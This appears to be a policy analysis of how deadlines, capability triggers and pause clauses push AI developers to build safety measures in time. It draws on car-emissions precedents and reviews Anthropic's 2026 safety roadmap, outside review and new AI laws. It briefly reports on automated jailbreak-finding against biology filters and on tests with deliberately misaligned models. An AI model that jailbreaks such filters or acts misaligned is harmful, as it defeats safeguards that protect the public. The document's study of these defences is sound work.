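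*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), a study of how the government carried out the 1970 law, attributes the investment in converters largely to the EPA's credibility as an enforcer and to competition between manufacturers. The early refusal mattered because a company that spent 1972 hoping for an extension could not be sure of getting one, and would have been in serious trouble if its rivals had working converters and it had none.

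California later tried to force carmakers to develop electric cars, but got less of what it demanded. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board ruled that 2 per cent of the cars the largest manufacturers sold there in 1998 must produce no emissions, rising to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. A panel of experts reported in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready in time. The following year the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002, and the manufacturers agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a demonstration. The board later let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count towards most of the 2003 quota, and loosened the rule again after carmakers sued.

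The quotas sped up research on batteries and electric motors, and they pushed manufacturers to build much cleaner petrol cars to earn credits. But electric cars did not arrive in large numbers until many years later. The converters already worked in prototypes and needed a few years of hard development, whereas a cheap battery with enough range needed scientific progress that no deadline could guarantee. Anthropic's filters and its ASL-4 security differ in much the same way.

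These cases suggest that a rule can be rewritten several times and still force firms to do a good deal of work, provided they can't count on another rewrite. They also suggest that someone other than the firm should decide whether to grant one. The carmakers had to persuade an agency, a court and eventually Congress that the standard was out of reach, and their competitors could prove them wrong. Anthropic was judging its own promise when it concluded that security against state attackers was not achievable in time. There is no sign that it had held back its research to reach that conclusion, and RAND had said much the same about the highest of its own security levels. But the arrangement would have rewarded a less scrupulous company for holding back research.

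California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, provides some outside enforcement. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can make material changes to the framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic can do so without changing its Responsible Scaling Policy because, as Williams and Freund note, it meets its legal obligations through a separate document.

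## Dated goals and other ways to get the work done early

When Anthropic dropped its pause clause in February 2026, it needed another way to make its staff start long projects early. It published a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which have calendar deadlines instead of capability thresholds, so nobody has to test a model or forecast its abilities to know when the work is due.

### How the roadmap works

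Many of the goals need people from different departments to work together, and Anthropic (2026) hopes publishing them will act as a forcing function, as it believes the old policy did for ASL-3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says the company will grade its own progress. The company may change a goal, but it will try not to weaken one just because it couldn't deliver. It has to report changes and missed goals in its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. Full-time employees can read the whole roadmap, while the public version leaves out details that might help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

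In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how the company chose the goals. For each proposal, the company asked who would have to take part and whether those people thought it was doable. It also tried to imagine situations where it would wish it had spent the effort on something else. For several goals, it published how confident it was of succeeding, which helps readers distinguish the goals it expected to meet from the riskier ones.

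### The record to October 2026

The table shows how Anthropic itself judged the goals it had finished or dropped by 19 October 2026, with the dates and confidence levels from its *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Achieved, with two projects |
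| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None given | Complete as of 8 July |
| List what extremely secure systems would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Achieved |
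| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate or high, depending on the part | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The two security projects matter most here because they address the problem that caused ASL-4 to fail. In one, Anthropic set out to build small-scale prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, for instance on isolated networks. In the other, it worked on a way to confirm that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which could reveal that an intruder had secretly altered a model.

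Ten days before the first project's initial deadline, Anthropic moved the deadline from May to September so that it could put more effort into routine security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The new date was still six months after the projects began, which fit the company's February goal that each project produce "a working answer to the key open questions" within six months.

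By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had looked into the systems that would take longest to change and listed the controls it would need. It had done little on physical security, another part of the plan. It now intends to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". That is more optimistic than its view in May, though isolating the machines that run a finished model is probably easier than isolating a whole research operation.

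This is encouraging, because the promise of state-proof security had led to little more than small improvements in over two years. But other things had changed besides the date: the new goals were much smaller, the company was richer, and the dangerous capabilities were closer. Work with a long lead time most needs a deadline, but the October roadmap sets no new one for either project.

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. In February Anthropic promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters, one at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It then tested an automated system on the eight questions the human participants had faced, against three generations of its biology filters. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 comparisons and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the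 bounties had run for weeks or months.

Anthropic had called this a research problem whose progress was hard to predict, but it finished almost three months early. The deadline may explain only part of that, since AI models improved quickly during 2026 and probably made the task easier. The bounty was also a modest standard, since the UK AI Security Institute had already done much better and Anthropic's larger aim was to stay ahead of state-backed attackers. The system finds holes in the filters, but someone still has to fix them.

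The goal on customer data was much easier. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company promised to write a report on how to improve its rules, and to announce within six weeks of finishing it whether a new goal would follow. It finished the report three days early and decided against a new goal. It said it had begun a major project on data retention and that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". That may be true, but the deadline produced an internal report, and the work that could improve safety has no public date.

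The alignment goal went worst. Claude's constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the public version current, check a sample of its training data against the constitution, use interpretability in its tests of each model's behaviour, and thoroughly challenge its own arguments that its models are aligned. In July it slightly loosened the first of these promises. It used to allow itself 90 days to publish a change after making it internally, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the changed version.

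Anthropic reports that it kept the constitution up to date and that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, it retired the goal in its current form and said it would think about which goals work best for alignment. The October roadmap has no replacement goal, although alignment is one of its four areas.

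Stopping a check that finds nothing new is sensible if the other reviews are good. The lack of a replacement is more worrying, and it suggests that deadlines don't solve the problem of unspecified safeguards. A company can promise to respond to a distant danger before it knows how, but it can't usefully set a date for work it can't describe.

### What the company can't show by grading itself

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to keep secret, which they call "grading its own homework". Anthropic's largest remaining security goal is to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list by July 2027, and the company will decide what counts as that.

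Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the company had published its reasons for retiring the alignment goal without judging whether those reasons were good.

The grades so far seem fairly honest, since a company that only wanted to look good would not have mentioned the neglected physical security or the limited testing. But they can't show whether the goals were ambitious enough, or how much of the work would have happened anyway. A developer can keep a perfect record by choosing goals like the two Anthropic was most confident about, which were to start some projects and to write a report.

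The red-teaming goal was better designed because Anthropic named the standard months in advance and later published a numerical comparison. Having an outsider run the comparison would improve the design further.

### Whether other developers have followed

Anthropic and Karnofsky hoped that other companies would publish roadmaps too. Karnofsky expected outsiders to compare the roadmaps, which would embarrass any company that wrote a perfunctory one. Amodei describes another way for good practices to spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

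Neither kind of pressure has clearly worked yet. No other leading developer is known to have published a comparable list of dated safety goals, and in October Anthropic still said it hoped others would. Companies do set public deadlines for things they want badly. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

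### Promising an outside review later

Anthropic's promise of outside review still depends on a capability threshold, but the company can practise such reviews before reaching it. As Karnofsky argued, a firm future duty creates pressure to gain experience now.

The duty applies when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public risk report that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

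A reviewer would then receive a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to write a public assessment. The people doing the review would not be allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from AI companies.

Karnofsky gives two reasons for delaying the review requirement. An unfair reviewer could do great damage, because the public would trust its judgment and the company couldn't respond with confidential evidence. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and some may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

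A promise can help with the second problem, because an organisation that expects regular reviews can hire experts and raise money. But Anthropic has guaranteed only that it will seek a review if the report is heavily redacted, at an unknown date. It has also revised the definition of the threshold twice since February. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create suitable organisations by committing to work with them. A promise to commission one full review every year, starting on a stated date, would be a much stronger signal of demand.

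Outside scrutiny has nevertheless grown before the threshold. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewer. By November, according to Amodei, the company was working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'. This is consistent with the idea that a future review requirement encourages companies to practice early, but Amodei presented the evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI, so the review clause may have had little influence on the decision to use them.

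### Minimum staffing and spending

A company could also promise resources instead of results, such as the minimum staffing or investment that Williams and Freund wanted for Anthropic's safety goals. They think this would cost relatively little. The obligation would start at once, so the company wouldn't need to forecast when a threshold will be reached. Such a promise would suit research whose results nobody can schedule, such as work on alignment.

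A company can spend the promised money without making anything safer. It can also change what it counts or set the minimum too low to matter. If Anthropic had promised to keep 5 per cent of its employees on security, the fall in the share working on security by May 2025 would not have broken the promise. Promising a fixed number of people would have been no better, because a fast-growing company can soon reach that number without giving safety more priority.

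Promises of resources can also fail. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team broke up in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told *Fortune* that it had never received that much. Audited quarterly reports of the computing power the team received would have exposed the shortfall sooner.

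### A legal duty to forecast

Anthropic's early policy promised internal forecasts, but outsiders had no right to see them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, goes further by requiring a developer to estimate when it will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also describe, in general terms, the safeguards it would need at each tier.

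With both a forecast and a lead time, anyone can calculate when the work has to start. In the earlier example, the threshold is equally likely to arrive at any time from month 12 to month 36, and the safeguard takes 18 months. The threshold has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by month 14.4, so a developer willing to accept only that much risk of being late should have started 3.6 months ago. One that accepts a 50 per cent risk can wait until month 6.

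The code doesn't require this calculation. A developer has to say when the danger might arrive and what safeguards it would then need. It doesn't have to say how long they will take to build or when work will begin, although that information would turn the forecast into a plan.

Other parts of the code also require companies to look ahead. A developer must act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, and at least once a year it must judge whether its framework suits how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. METR (2025) published an example framework, drawn mainly from the code, that includes a section for the estimated timelines.

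The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to comply with binding law, which the Commission has been able to enforce in full since 2 August 2026. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Someone also has to judge whether a forecast is plausible. When the Commission published the chapter in 2025, the experts who had led its drafting warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. If the office lacks such staff, a developer could give a conveniently late estimate and face few questions.

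### Laws and agreements with dates

American rules set more deadlines but mostly require documents. Large developers in California must publish a framework and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents.

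Such deadlines do get companies to write documents, as the one in the Seoul commitments did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. The institute thought the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

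In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore hire auditors before the standards are settled, but the deadline applies whether or not anyone has built a dangerous model. Once hired, the auditors could later check whether long projects are on schedule.

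None of these rules sets a date for a particular safeguard, such as security that can withstand attacks by states. Such a date would be hard to set, as California found with electric cars, because lawmakers can't know how long an invention will take. They could more easily set dates for steps a company controls, such as publishing a plan or testing a prototype.

### Triggers, deadlines or both

Staff can count back from a deadline to decide when to start, but the danger may arrive before the deadline. A capability threshold applies however quickly the danger arrives, but staff may have no obvious date to start work.

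In the running example, suppose a company with only a trigger puts the work off until month 12 and finishes the safeguard in month 30. It pauses if the threshold arrives before then. A second company sets a deadline of month 18 and starts now, but it has no pause clause, so it will run a dangerous model without the safeguard if the threshold comes first. A third company has both the deadline and the pause clause. The last column shows what happens if AI advances faster than expected and the threshold arrives between months 6 and 18, with every month equally likely.

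| Design | Average shortfall if the forecast is right | Average shortfall if AI advances faster |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a pause, late start | 6.75 months of pause | 18 months of pause |
| Deadline without a pause | 0.75 months without the safeguard | 6 months without the safeguard |
| Deadline with a pause | 0.75 months of pause | 6 months of pause |

Combining a deadline with a pause is the best of the three options, because the deadline shortens any pause and the pause protects the public if the deadline is too late. Each part also makes the other more credible, since a company is more likely to accept a pause of a few weeks than one of a year and a half. But the combination still works only if people know how to build the safeguard and the company will really pause.

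Anthropic's current policy combines the two only in part. It lists several roadmap goals as planned safeguards for the automated research threshold, which Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly reach as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then. One of them, central records that AI can search for suspicious activity throughout the company's development work, is due on 1 January 2027, but the broad programme of security improvements isn't due until July.

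The company has also been slow to revise its public forecast. Anthropic (2026) gave the same estimate of early 2027 in its May roadmap and had not changed it by October. In between, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. A dated goal can keep up with the danger only if somebody brings the date forward when the forecast changes.

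If the threshold arrives before the goals are met, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and when all competitors with similar models can make strong arguments that their own are safe. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision until stopping is hardest.

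Amodei would respond to a fast advance by slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can catch up. In the last column of the table, a slowdown that delayed reaching the threshold by six months would cut the second company's average time without the safeguard from 6 months to 1.5. That is a large gain for a fairly short delay, provided the company keeps working on the safeguard and the slowdown also applies to its rivals.
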